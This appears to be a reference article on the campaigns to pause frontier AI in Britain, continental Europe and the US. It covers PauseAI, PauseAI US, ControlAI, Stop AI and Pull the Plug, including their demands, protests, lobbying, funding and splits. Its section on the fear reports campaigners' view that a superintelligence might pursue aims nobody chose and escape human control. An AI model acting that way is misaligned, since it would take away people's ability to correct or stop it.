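# Campaigns to pause AI in Britain, continental Europe and the United States

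## What a pause on AI means and who campaigns for one

Campaigners use "a pause on AI" to mean a halt to training AI systems more powerful than today's until their makers can show they are safe. The pause would apply to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and not to most other software. The idea reached a wide public in March 2023 through the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that urged laboratories to stop such training for at least six months. Two months later Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI to press governments for a longer, legally binding halt. Campaigners have since organised in Britain, across continental Europe and in the United States. Their demands differ, and some have publicly split from one another.

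### The demand

A proposal by PauseAI (2024), dated October 2024, would forbid anyone to train a general AI system more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, without a guarantee that it is safe. The rule would cover any system that meets at least one of three tests: more than a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training, or capabilities likely to exceed GPT-4's. An inspector could check the first two, but the third requires judging a system before it exists, and a developer would have a strong incentive to contest that judgement. The rule would not cover narrow tools, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer.

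GPT-4 is now a poor threshold for a pause, because developers have since released many stronger models and the products people use daily are well beyond it. The charter that PauseAI (2026) issued in March 2026 refers only to "the most powerful AI systems", without a model name or number, so negotiators would have to set a new threshold.

Enforcement would fall to a new international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The agency would license training runs above a much lower size threshold (PauseAI suggests a billion parameters) and approve each model's release after testers had checked it for dangerous abilities. To catch secret training, governments could track specialised chips, monitor electricity use, inspect data centres and encourage whistleblowers. Much of this depends on the chips, whose supply chain runs through very few companies.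 PauseAI concedes that the scheme weakens as training gets cheaper, because tracking large chip orders would not catch someone who could one day build a dangerous system on consumer hardware. It therefore suggests considering limits on publishing training methods and on progress in computer hardware, which would be much more intrusive than a pause on training alone.

The conditions for ending the halt are less settled. Under the 2024 proposal, it would last until developers could guarantee safety and governments had secured democratic control. It would never end if nobody solved the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI system reliably do what its makers intend. The 2026 charter instead requires binding international safety standards and states that a permanent stop is not the aim. This condition looks easier to meet, because governments could agree on standards without anyone having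 solved alignment. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement concerns superintelligence, AI that would outperform people at virtually all intellectual tasks. Its signatories want a prohibition at least until there is broad scientific consensus that the work is safe, and strong public support for it. PauseAI's *We screened an AI safety documentary in Parliament* describes that demand as closely aligned with the group's own, though the statement targets a future kind of system and PauseAI would stop training runs now.

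Campaigners want a treaty because a country that stopped alone would take all the losses while every country shared the reduction in risk. PauseAI's *Mitigating pause failures* describes this as a tragedy of the commons and warns that the first human-level AI might then come from a developer that refused to cooperate. Yet the 2024 proposal also urges individual countries, above all the United States, to pause at once. These positions are consistent only if a national pause is a first step towards a treaty, since PauseAI does not expect any country to hold back for long while others continue. In practice, campaigners ask each government for something different. In September 2026 Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, wanted Donald Trump to negotiate a pause treaty with Xi Jinping, and Andy Burnham to announce that Britain would convene a summit on one. Specialists do most of the drafting.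 *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025), for example, presents a treaty design by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

### The fear and the objections

Campaigners for a pause fear that people will lose control of AI. A superintelligence might pursue aims that nobody chose for it, people might be unable to stop it, and humanity might not survive. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* says that such a system could arrive before 2030 and that no method exists to contain it. Experts disagree widely about the odds. PauseAI's *FAQ* gives estimates from AI safety researchers that range from 2% to 97% and average 30%; among AI researchers in general, the mean is about 14% and the median 5%. At least half of the wider group therefore put the risk at 5% or less, and higher estimates from a minority raise the mean. All of these figures are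 guesses, because there are no past cases to go on, and PauseAI itself warns that safety researchers tend to enter the field because they already worry. It argues that even a 14% risk is too high, since nobody would board an aeroplane whose engineers gave it that chance of crashing.

Opponents object that rivals, especially China, would keep developing AI. *Every Debate On Pausing AI* is a comic dialogue in which a supporter proposes a mutual pause and an opponent keeps attacking a unilateral one. The supporter has a point, but offering a mutual pause does not show that China would agree to it or that inspectors would detect cheating. On China's willingness, PauseAI notes that the country already regulates AI strictly and was the only one to mention a possible pause when the UN Security Council discussed AI safety. Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, argues that the United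 States could also bring China to agree through technical briefings, concessions or threats. On inspection, he points out that the necessary machines come from a handful of factories and sit in enormous buildings at known locations. Both arguments are plausible, but no government has tested either.

A pause would also delay benefits, for instance in medicine. Campaigners answer that narrow AI could keep improving, and that many of them are technology enthusiasts who joined the cause reluctantly. But a pause would still stop work on the general-purpose systems from which developers expect the most, and campaigners accept that loss in order to gain time.

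Other critics care more about what AI is already doing to people. When heads of AI companies called for a pause in September 2026, Evan Greer, director of the American digital rights group Fight for the Future, responded in *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) that nobody could trust the industry to regulate itself. Greer wanted companies to answer for the harm they had already done. Some sceptics go further and suspect that talk of extinction is a sales technique. PauseAI replies that scientists and activists raised the risk from the early 2000s, while OpenAI did not mention it in a company post until May 2023. Concern about present harm need not compete with concern about extinction, and Greer wanted regulation to deal with both. PauseAI's proposal includes a ban on training with copyrighted material and liability for developers whose systems people use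 to commit crimes.

Some people in the AI safety community have doubts too. A contributor to the online discussion *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?* called the protests "juvenile and unserious", and others think a pause is unachievable. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes answer that believing the race is unstoppable helps make it unstoppable. They add that an organised body of worried voters would help any serious safety policy, with or without a pause. That is a sensible fallback, but it makes it harder to tell whether the campaign has failed.

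### Who the campaigners are

PauseAI is an international network that began in Utrecht. Its national groups, including PauseAI UK, PauseAI France and PauseAI Germany, belong to a federation with a common message. Volunteers do much of the work, which PauseAI contrasts with safety organisations that rely solely on paid employees. The volunteers hold lawful protests, write to politicians and recruit in their own towns. Da Rui and Fournes see the protests as a way to show the size and seriousness of public support, and they try hard to look mainstream.

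PauseAI US shares PauseAI's name and its aim of a treaty, but it is not a branch of PauseAI and has separate leadership, money and strategy. Holly Elmore, who trained as an evolutionary biologist and worked on wild animal welfare, founded and leads it. According to PauseAI, PauseAI US registered as a Californian nonprofit in January 2024. Separate registration does not by itself show independence, since PauseAI UK is also a company in its own right. PauseAI's *About Us* still listed Elmore among the heads of national chapters in early 2026, so outsiders could understandably have mistaken PauseAI US for a branch. PauseAI publicly cut the tie in *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, on the ground that attacks on people's character conflict with its commitment to nonviolence. In its recruitment notice, PauseAI US calls for a treaty and for federal and state safeguards, and describes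 local organising as the "heart and soul" of the movement.

ControlAI, which grew out of the AI start-up Conjecture in 2023, wants governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence. It works mainly through meetings and holds no demonstrations. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* calls it the most professionalised of these groups. It has had the most success in Britain. By its own count, it has briefed more than 400 lawmakers in Britain, the United States, Canada and Germany since November 2024.

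Stop AI, an American group, wants a permanent ban on human-level AI and uses civil disobedience to pursue it. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter started it in 2024 after a quarrel over tactics. Elmore said she had "kicked them out" of Pause AI because they wanted to break the law (Goldman 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*). Members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices in San Francisco, and police arrested three of them there in February 2025. In April 2026 the group said that it had removed both founders the year before and that its current leaders remain committed to nonviolence.

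The British group Pull the Plug marches with PauseAI, but a pause is not its main demand. Harry Atkinson, a former story editor in film, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, set it up at the end of 2025. On its *About Us* page, the group demands citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people hear experts and then make decisions on AI that the government must carry out. It opposes the power of American technology companies and the effects of AI on work, communities and the environment. Lurken told Transformer, for its article *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, that there were "good points on both sides" of the argument over present harms versus future catastrophe.

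### Briefers and constituents

Professional lobbyists and constituents put different kinds of pressure on politicians. Da Rui and Fournes illustrate this with an imaginary member of the European Parliament who hears an excellent briefing from ControlAI, believes it, and does nothing, because none of her voters has ever written to her about it. Letters from constituents would give her a reason to act. They can be clumsy, because their effect depends on how many people took the trouble to write and whether those people will remember at the next election. This grassroots lobbying takes training, and the programme in *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, an account of a gathering of pause campaigners, included lobbying lessons alongside meetings and a protest.

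The theory is attractive, but the people who proposed it run an organisation that depends on it. After a reader pointed to a one-off executive ban, Fournes conceded that it would be too strong to claim that politicians never act without a constituency. His narrower claim is that a lasting, international commitment against the wishes of a powerful industry needs organised voters behind it. The roles of ControlAI and PauseAI also overlap, since ControlAI gives the public a tool for writing to their representatives and PauseAI's volunteers sometimes brief politicians.

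### Measuring traction

Traction means a measurable response to a campaign. The available measures are turnout at protests, membership, public backing from politicians, and changes in policy, though any of them can be misleading.

PauseAI and Pull the Plug organised a march in London in February 2026. Transformer put attendance at about 300 at its peak, while Pull the Plug claimed 500 over the whole day, including an indoor assembly afterwards. People came to object to data centres, the copying of artists' work and the power of technology companies as well as to the risk of extinction, so neither figure measures how many wanted a pause.

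Membership figures are even less reliable. PauseAI reported more than 600 members in 2025, and a year later da Rui and Fournes wrote of thousands of supporters and volunteers. The movement may have grown, or "supporters and volunteers" may include people who do less than members. Most figures for turnout and membership come from the organisers, who are often raising money when they publish them. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, collected summaries from many such groups and warned that most had written their own and that nobody had independently verified the claims. Press reports help, but the Future of Life Institute funds the publisher of one outlet, Transformer, and is also, according to Goldman, PauseAI's largest single funder.

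Politicians' backing is easier to check because their names are public. ControlAI lists more than 125 British lawmakers as supporters of its campaign. But signing is easy, and agreeing that AI could cause extinction does not commit a lawmaker to vote for a halt. The total also includes both MPs and members of the House of Lords, and the Lords have no constituents to answer to.

Policy change matters most, and it is the hardest of the four to attribute to anyone. In 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. PauseAI credited its volunteers "and others" who had contacted their senators, but with a margin of 98 votes, probably no single group decided the outcome. The vote also preserved the states' power to regulate AI but did not pause AI development.

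## 2023 to mid-2024: the first protests and the first national groups

In an open letter of 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies for a six-month pause, during which laboratories would work with outside experts to write shared safety rules that independent auditors would check. The pause had to be public and verifiable, and include every major developer. Governments were to impose a moratorium only if the companies could not arrange a pause quickly. By August 2026 the letter had 31,810 signatures.

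No leading laboratory stopped, but the fear behind the letter spread among people with power, as *Could AI lead us to extinction?* (Khatsenkova, 2023) reported that June. About 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, had also acknowledged the danger. Neither the statement nor Sunak called for a pause.

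### From a chat server to the street

Joep Meindertsma took leave from running his software company to start PauseAI that May. Goldman traces the group's name to the open letter. Meindertsma told Khatsenkova that he saw a "real chance" of someone inventing a superintelligent machine within "the next couple of months", which helps explain why PauseAI held its first protests within weeks of its founding.

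He also changed the order of the letter's requests. In a press release for the Brussels protest, PauseAI (2023) argued that companies would not stop voluntarily, because any that did would lose ground to competitors. It therefore asked governments to agree at an international summit to impose a pause.

Volunteers met, discussed plans and signed up for protests on the chat service Discord, and by mid-June PauseAI had nearly 300 members. Since they lived in several countries, the first protests took place in three cities within five days. PauseAI's list of past protests starts with Google DeepMind in London from 19 to 22 May, followed by OpenAI in San Francisco on 20 May and Microsoft in Brussels on 23 May. But on its *About Us* page, PauseAI counts the Brussels protest as its first public action. Perhaps the volunteers in London and San Francisco were using the name before PauseAI was much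 of an organisation.

Joseph Miller and Alistair Stewart set up a table and a banner outside DeepMind's headquarters in King's Cross, London, and handed out academic papers and chocolate brownies, according to Valentine Jones's *Warning… 'governments are racing ahead' with AI*. The organisers had hoped for up to 30 people. Foot's *Tech firms urged to put the brakes on AI* describes a "two-man demo" that only the local paper, the Islington Tribune, reported.

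About five people came to the Brussels protest, which lasted little more than an hour at lunchtime. They chose Microsoft because it had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, but they wanted governments, and the European Union in particular, to hold a summit. Politico and Euronews both covered the protest. It drew more coverage than London's, though the crowd was hardly bigger. It probably helped that the volunteers had a press release in Dutch and English and stood in a district full of reporters who cover the EU.

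Anyone could organise a PauseAI protest. In its guide to organising one, PauseAI advises volunteers to pick a relevant place, a date when something is happening there if possible, and a clear request, perhaps to a named politician. They can then write a press release and add a page to PauseAI's website. A volunteer who kept organising protests was in effect the national group. The British group became a limited company on 28 December 2023, according to PauseAI's *Legal information*, but it had little more than a name and an organiser. In spring 2025, one person still largely ran it, and its biggest protest had drawn fewer than 50 people, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*.

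PauseAI was Dutch, but Britain was its busiest country from the start. Of the 15 entries on PauseAI's list of protests up to February 2024, seven are for Britain, four for the United States, two for continental Europe, one for Melbourne and one for a day of protests in several countries. PauseAI marks two of the listed protests, one in London and one in San Francisco, as not officially its own.

### Bletchley Park

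In November 2023 the British government held a summit at Bletchley Park, north of London, where officials, technology executives and researchers discussed the safety of frontier AI. Meindertsma had asked for a government to call a summit, but there is no sign that PauseAI brought this one about. Sunak was already interested. In a 2023 article arguing for a pause, Barten and Meindertsma pointed to the £100 million that his government was putting into AI safety research.

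The summit gave campaigners a date to organise around and a host to address, but its organisers did not share their aim. According to a PauseAI press release (2023), Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the event, called a pause "premature" and did not expect the summit to produce "hard controls". Meindertsma replied that he welcomed British leadership but saw too little urgency.

PauseAI held its first international day of protest on 21 October, less than two weeks before the summit. The day before, Elmore (2023) announced in *TOMORROW* that there would be seven locations in six countries, including San Francisco, Boston and London's Parliament Square, and billed the protest as the largest on AI safety so far. One participant estimated the crowd at one location to be 30 to 40 people. On 1 November PauseAI also protested at Bletchley Park itself, which it lists among its milestones without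 an attendance figure.

Other groups also campaigned around the summit. Campaign for AI Safety (2023), a separate advocacy group, paid for a few billboards in London and noted that ControlAI was running a larger campaign there. ControlAI had also commissioned a YouGov poll in which 60% of respondents in Britain supported a global ban on AI smarter than humans. But almost none of the people who supported a ban were prepared to spend a Saturday protesting in Parliament Square, which took more effort than answering a poll.

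The countries at Bletchley signed a declaration that recognised the possibility of catastrophic harm. Meindertsma considered it a small first step and wanted binding treaties like the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. According to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*, participants also planned to meet every six months, with the next meeting in South Korea in May 2024. This plan may have mattered as much to the campaign as the declaration, because campaigners now knew months ahead when ministers would next discuss AI.

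### A separate American organisation

Holly Elmore started as a lone organiser. She said in the Future of Life Institute's *Holly Elmore* that after the open letter she saw an approach "that wasn't being tried". Her protest outside Meta's San Francisco office in September 2023 is the American protest that PauseAI's list marks as unofficial. In *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*, Elmore writes that individual gifts of about $400 to $10,000 and a grant made to her personally allowed her to leave her job, but that she needed an organisation with charitable status to approach foundations.

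PauseAI US registered on 24 January 2024. Elmore sought charitable status for it, which would let donors deduct their gifts from tax. She also sought a different tax status for a sister body, PauseAI US Action Fund, which would leave it freer to lobby. Approval can take more than a year and a half. In the meantime Manifund, a charity that sponsors new projects, let PauseAI US receive grants under Manifund's charitable status. Elmore was both the director and the only fundraiser. She said that, for political reasons, Open Philanthropy, then one of the largest funders of AI safety work, would not support the group, so it depended on smaller donors.

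This account suggests that Elmore set up a separate body because of money and American law, not a quarrel with PauseAI Global in Utrecht. The British group had become a company a month earlier, but it was still a division of PauseAI Global, which paid its costs, and it did not raise its own money. Elmore had her own donors before she had a company, so PauseAI Global had no financial control over her.

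The two organisations shared an aim and an insistence on lawful protest. PauseAI asked protesters to read a code of conduct before the Brussels demonstration. PauseAI US has its volunteers sign a commitment to nonviolence and obeying the law, vets their signs, and appoints someone to keep the pavement clear, according to a statement that accompanies a forum copy of WIRED's *OpenAI Locks Down San Francisco Offices*. Both groups announced protests on the same website. Elmore called PauseAI "the overarching name of the movement" and her group its official American organisation. The shared name was useful while the groups got on, but it confused volunteers when they split in 2026.

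### Ministries and laboratories

Less than three weeks after registering, PauseAI US protested outside OpenAI's San Francisco office. Dozens of people gathered on the evening of 12 February 2024 as employees were leaving work, according to VentureBeat's *Protesters gather outside OpenAI office opposing military AI and AGI*. The month before, OpenAI had dropped a ban on military uses from its usage policy, and reports soon followed that it was working with the Pentagon. The protesters wanted OpenAI to take no military clients. Elmore's larger complaint was that the company could rewrite its rules whenever they became inconvenient. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had said in June 2023 that the board could fire him, but when it tried to in November, he stayed. Elmore concluded that only outside regulation would constrain the company.

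PauseAI US ran the protest with No AGI, a small group led by Sam Kirchner, who later co-founded Stop AI. Elmore would accept human-level AI if developers could make it safe, but Kirchner did not want anyone to build it at all, partly because he thought people would lose the meaning they find in work. The event page (PauseAI, 2024) lists a British protest for the same day, with the location undecided.

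The next round of protests took place on 13 May 2024, just over a week before the summit in Seoul. Gordon (2024), in *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development*, reported protests in 13 countries, among them Britain, Germany, Norway, Brazil, Australia and the United States. DailyAI's *PauseAI protestors demand a halt to training of AI models* (2024) counted 14 cities, or about one per country. On its page for the protests, PauseAI (2024) asked the ministers going to Seoul to regulate AI before training begins, arguing that once someone has created a dangerous capability, it is very hard to stop others from getting it.

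In London, the protesters stood outside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the ministry responsible for AI. In San Francisco, they returned to OpenAI, which announced a more advanced model the same day. KQED, the local public broadcaster, reported that about a dozen people came, with signs such as "Quit your job at OpenAI. Trust your conscience." OpenAI did not reply to KQED's request for comment. PauseAI was reaching more countries, but February's protest in San Francisco had been several times larger.

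These targets made sense. A British minister was about to attend a meeting on the subject of the protest and could be asked to raise a pause there. The people building the most powerful systems worked in San Francisco, where protesters could ask them directly to resign. But an engineer who resigns does not bind anyone else, and a company can ignore a crowd of twelve. Ministers could negotiate rules for every company, though European campaigners had no say over the agenda and, after Bletchley, no summit nearby until Paris in 2025.

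The division was never complete. Miller and Stewart had begun at DeepMind in London, and campaigners in New York protested at the United Nations in June 2023. American groups could also have built their protests around the summits, since American officials attended them. They probably saw less need to, because OpenAI was a short journey away.

### Doubts about protest

The organisers were very unsure whether protesting would help. Nine days before the protests of October 2023, Miller, Elmore and Meindertsma (2023) published *The International PauseAI Protest*, which included a long list of questions they could not answer. They claimed confidence only that the risk was unacceptable on the current course. Protests might turn AI safety into a partisan issue, or lose safety advocates the trust they had built inside laboratories and governments. But public pressure might also give politicians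 a mandate to regulate, and a demand for a pause might make moderate proposals look more reasonable.

They also separated the merits of a pause from the merits of asking for one. A pause could do harm if computer chips kept improving and developers leapt ahead as soon as it ended, a problem known as hardware overhang. Even then, demanding a pause might push companies to take more care. Alternatively, a pause might be a good idea, but campaigning for it might make companies hostile to the whole subject of extinction. Elmore made a simpler appeal for the October protests, writing that turning up in person shows concern "in a way that humans instinctively understand" and that money or expertise cannot replace it.

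Some sceptics, such as Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, rejected the fear itself. She mocked the extinction statement as technology leaders overpromising what their products could do. Others doubted that the campaigners had enough support. *Go Mobilize*, a 2023 study of what AI campaigners could learn from protests against genetically modified crops, noted that small AI protests had won outsized coverage but that the movement lacked political allies. The five people in Brussels did receive such coverage, and Clifford's answer before Bletchley is consistent with a lack of political allies.

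By May 2024 some commentators thought the movement was finished. Tyler Cowen, a Bloomberg columnist, said the AI safety movement had peaked with the open letter and was now "dead", Semafor reported. He was wrong about the protesters, who marched through London in far greater numbers in 2026. Far fewer people went to the Seoul summit than to the one at Bletchley, and many countries stayed away. The journalist Chris Stokel-Walker took this as evidence that the effort to reach a global agreement was faltering. His point was more awkward for PauseAI than Cowen's, because its plan depended on governments using these meetings to negotiate a pause.

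## The United States, mid-2024 to August 2026

In the summer of 2024 California nearly enacted the first American law against catastrophes caused by frontier AI. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill, SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan and be able to shut a model down. The state's attorney general could have sued them if a model caused mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage. PauseAI US supported the bill even though developers that complied could have kept training larger models.

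The group's organising director, Felix De Simone, ran online workshops where volunteers learned to email and phone state legislators during the hearings, as PauseAI US (2024) told donors that November. Other organisations did far more, including the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, which was one of the bill's three formal sponsors, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, which backed it in public. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. The legislature passed the bill in August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, objecting that it singled out the largest models, whether or not anyone used them for risky purposes, and might give the public a false sense of security.

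PauseAI US then tried to bypass the governor by working with Gabriel Weil, a law professor, on a measure to put before California's voters in 2026. It would have imposed strict liability, making developers pay for harm their systems caused even if they had been careful. The group still had to find funders, and gathering enough signatures in California usually costs millions of dollars. Wiener returned to the legislature with a weaker bill, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. Newsom signed it in September 2025. Wiener and an expert panel that Newsom appointed after the veto shaped the law, and pause campaigners had little to do with it.

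### Three employees and some volunteers

PauseAI US had three employees in late 2024: Elmore, De Simone and Lee Green, who ran operations. Their salaries came to $260,000 a year, out of planned costs of nearly $300,000, and the group had money only until the end of December. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant programme financed largely by the Estonian investor Jaan Tallinn, had given it some early grants but nothing in the main round. An emergency appeal raised $100,000, which PauseAI US described as more than a third of what it needed for 2025. Most of this apparently came from one supporter, who donated $90,000 in Bitcoin.

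One reader of the appeal wondered whether the big funders' refusals were a reason for others not to give. Another pointed out that many of those funders had invested in AI companies. Elmore agrees with the second reader. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, a bitter farewell to effective altruism (the philanthropic movement that supplies much of AI safety's money and staff), she accused the movement's largest funder of serving Anthropic's interests. A conflict of interest could explain the refusals, but so could doubt about whether protests work, and Elmore's post has no figures that would settle the question. In the comments she argued that shifting public opinion helps many safety measures short of a pause. A reader then asked for figures on the group's achievements and costs.

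The same post gave the group's projected annual budget as $440,000, still with three employees, and its target for 2026 as $1 million. In May, the Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) announced a $200,000 grant, which would cover almost half of the $440,000.

Protests were the core of the programme. PauseAI US planned one every quarter, usually outside an AI company, with leafleting and a social event in between. Transformer called these protests small. Elmore complained that effective altruists stayed away and that they then cited the low turnout as proof that the idea was unpopular. She may be right about their reasoning, but the company still sees a small protest.

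The group's growth was easier to see outside San Francisco. It recruited volunteers to lead local groups for five to ten hours a week, according to a notice from PauseAI US, and by the spring of 2026 these volunteers came from places as far apart as New York, Boise and Anchorage. One had recruited people in the queue for a music festival. Another had won over a representative's office after pestering it for weeks. A third had set up a table with a petition. Passers-by who saw "AI" on the banner first asked whether the organisers were for or against it, and many signed as soon as they heard "against". This is encouraging for recruitment, but someone who signs that quickly may dislike chatbots or data centres and have no opinion on a treaty. Elmore doesn't consider this a problem, because she regards PauseAI US as a coalition of everyone who wants a pause, for whatever reason.

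*Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, a participant's account, reports about 30 local groups in April 2026 and a goal of about 75 by the end of the year. PauseAI US states on its donation page that it has "founded" more than 50 groups in 25 states. The donation page's figure may be more recent, or it may include groups that have since lapsed.

### Sixty meetings in Washington

De Simone moved to Washington in August 2024 after working on state environmental campaigns. By November he had spoken to 16 congressional offices, choosing members of both parties and of committees that deal with science, commerce or AI. He reported that many staff had never heard anyone argue that people might lose control of AI, and that they were more receptive than he had expected, though only "occasionally" open to a pause.

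A potential donor asked what PauseAI US could add when several better-connected organisations were already lobbying Congress about AI safety. Elmore answered that her group's authority came from ordinary supporters rather than expertise or money, and that its larger demand would make the others' requests look moderate. Scholars of social movements call this last idea the radical flank effect. The effect can also hurt moderate groups, if politicians come to associate every safety proposal with the people making the most extreme one.

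The group's largest effort in Congress was PauseCon, a conference in Washington in April 2026. De Simone arranged meetings with congressional staff for at least sixty people. Volunteers first asked for a treaty to halt frontier AI and for a public statement about the risk of extinction. As a compromise, they could ask for support for the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bill by the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal that would set up federal testing of advanced systems. The bill had been stuck in the Senate Commerce Committee for months.

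The participant, who worked for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and was therefore sympathetic, came away impressed but found the meetings hard to judge because staffers are expected to be polite. Representative Veronica Escobar of Texas had agreed to meet two of the visitors in person, but because of a vote she only had time to say hello. All the offices on the participant's own schedule belonged to Democrats, who had little influence over committees that Republicans controlled. Some volunteers from New Jersey left one meeting with possible introductions to two more offices. The volunteers also protested outside the Capitol. Organisers had promised their "largest demonstration ever" in the invitation, PauseAI's *PauseCon US*, but protests are common in Washington and few outsiders paid attention to this one.

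PauseAI US reports that it has held 194 meetings with lawmakers and prompted more than 5,000 calls and emails. Even if every message went to Congress, each of its 535 members would have received only about nine on average. Staff might remember nine constituents who contacted them about a treaty, especially if they also visited, but that few probably wouldn't make a member worry about losing the seat.

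### "The idiots who want China to win"

Connor Leahy, who runs the start-up from which ControlAI grew, told the audience at PauseCon about meeting a famously rude congressional staffer, who asked whether Leahy's side were "the idiots who want China to win". Leahy answered that a pause by one country would obviously be foolish, and that the United States should negotiate as it had in the Cold War. This apparently made the staffer think.

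PauseAI US taught its volunteers to give a similar reply, to add that China has said publicly that it does not want to lose control of AI, and to make the usual argument that inspectors could track the chips. De Simone relies on a more basic claim. He tells congressional offices that superintelligence is a "doomsday device" that would destroy its makers along with everyone else, rather than a weapon that belongs to whoever builds it first.

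Most of the disagreement depends on that claim. If the United States could control a superintelligence, arriving second might be a disaster and a politician has good reason to race, but there is nothing to win if nobody could control one. A staffer who has not accepted that nobody could will hear the rest of the argument as a request to risk trusting China. The Cold War comparison is also weaker than campaigners suggest. Washington and Moscow limited their missiles after both had built thousands and could count each other's by satellite, whereas a pause would require the United States and China to stop before either has a superintelligence.

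After Donald Trump won the presidency in November 2024, a reader asked Elmore whether the new administration's concern with China would make lobbying for a pause harder. She did not deny that it would, but said the group would make the same case to whoever held office and that the added difficulty was a reason to stay in Washington.

### Who may regulate AI

American states have passed most of the country's AI laws, and since 2025 technology companies and their allies have tried to get the federal government to override them. This matters to pause campaigners because a state legislature is much easier to reach than Congress. Defeating these efforts would preserve existing laws such as SB 53 but would not slow the training of new models.

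The first attempt to override state AI laws was the ten-year moratorium in Trump's budget bill, which the Senate rejected almost unanimously in July 2025. PauseAI US credits about 500 calls from its supporters with helping to prevent the override. The calls may have mattered in a few offices, but they were a small part of the opposition. Republicans who wanted to protect their own states' powers did more to defeat the moratorium than anyone who feared extinction from AI. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had objected to it. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator, represented Tennessee, which has a law protecting musicians from AI imitations. She negotiated a compromise and then abandoned it, and support for the moratorium collapsed.

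Supporters of an override tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill. Action Network's *Stop Congress from deregulating AI*, a campaign page that asked people to contact their representatives, called this a "back door". Its arguments concerned chatbots, robotaxis, surveillance and data centres, not superintelligence. Congress left the override out of the final bill.

Trump responded with an executive order in December 2025. He directed the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. States with laws on that list could lose some federal money for broadband. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so state laws stand unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them.

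That is why the companies kept lobbying. According to *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* (2026), a news story that Senator Elizabeth Warren's office reposted, they were pressing Congress harder for a single national rule in early June 2026, barely a day after Trump signed a further order on advanced AI, although the chances of passing one that year were shrinking. Two weeks later more than 130 organisations asked congressional leaders to reject a bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Demand Progress, the advocacy group that organised the letter, argued in *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026) that the bill would stop states from regulating AI at all. The signatories it named first were a large trade union, an environmental group and two organisations that work on consumer rights and clean government. Pause campaigners also wanted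 the bill rejected, but they did not lead the coalition.

### Money on the other side

Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counted about 3,570 people who lobbied the federal government on AI in 2025, nearly seven for every member of Congress. The total includes lobbyists for charities as well as companies. For lobbying, PauseAI US had De Simone and any volunteers who could travel to Washington.

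The gap in election spending was even wider. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other investors launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to spend on candidates who favour light regulation. PauseAI US's annual budget is less than half of one per cent of that. The fund's first declared target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state AI safety bill and was running for Congress. Targeting him also served as a warning to other politicians who might sponsor such a bill.

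PauseAI US could not have backed candidates even with the money, because American tax law forbids charities to support or oppose them. The largest counterweight came from within the industry, when Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which backs candidates who want AI safeguards. Those candidates may well support laws like SB 53, but Anthropic trains frontier models and was not funding candidates who would stop it from doing so.

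### Stop AI

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who founded Stop AI in 2024, were impatient with all of this. Elmore later complained that after she expelled them, they "basically" stole PauseAI's name. Outsiders do confuse the two groups.

On 22 February 2025, members of Stop AI chained and padlocked the front doors of OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and sat down in front of them. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*, police offered to let them continue if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. They refused, and officers cut the chain.

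The group was almost as hostile to people who shared its fears. That same month a protester climbed on stage at an effective altruism conference and called one of the speakers a murderer. The speaker chaired the trust that helps govern Anthropic. In April another protester shouted through an event with Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who has also warned of extinction. These stunts made enemies of likely supporters, and it is hard to see whom they could have persuaded.

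Reichstadter's next protest was a hunger strike in September 2025, when he was one of three people who refused food outside AI companies' offices. He sat outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco and demanded that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, meet him, acknowledge the danger and call for an end to the technology's development. After 30 days Amodei had not replied, and Reichstadter stopped because his "body was beginning to shut down", he told the local news site Gazetteer SF (*A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*, 2026). A hunger strike relies on its target being publicly embarrassed to let the striker die. Reichstadter's drew some press coverage but no concession.

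The group did get national attention in early November, when a member of the protesters' legal team served Sam Altman with a subpoena on stage at a San Francisco theatre, where he was appearing with the basketball coach Steve Kerr. The subpoena ordered Altman to give evidence at the protesters' trial, but a court quashed it in December.

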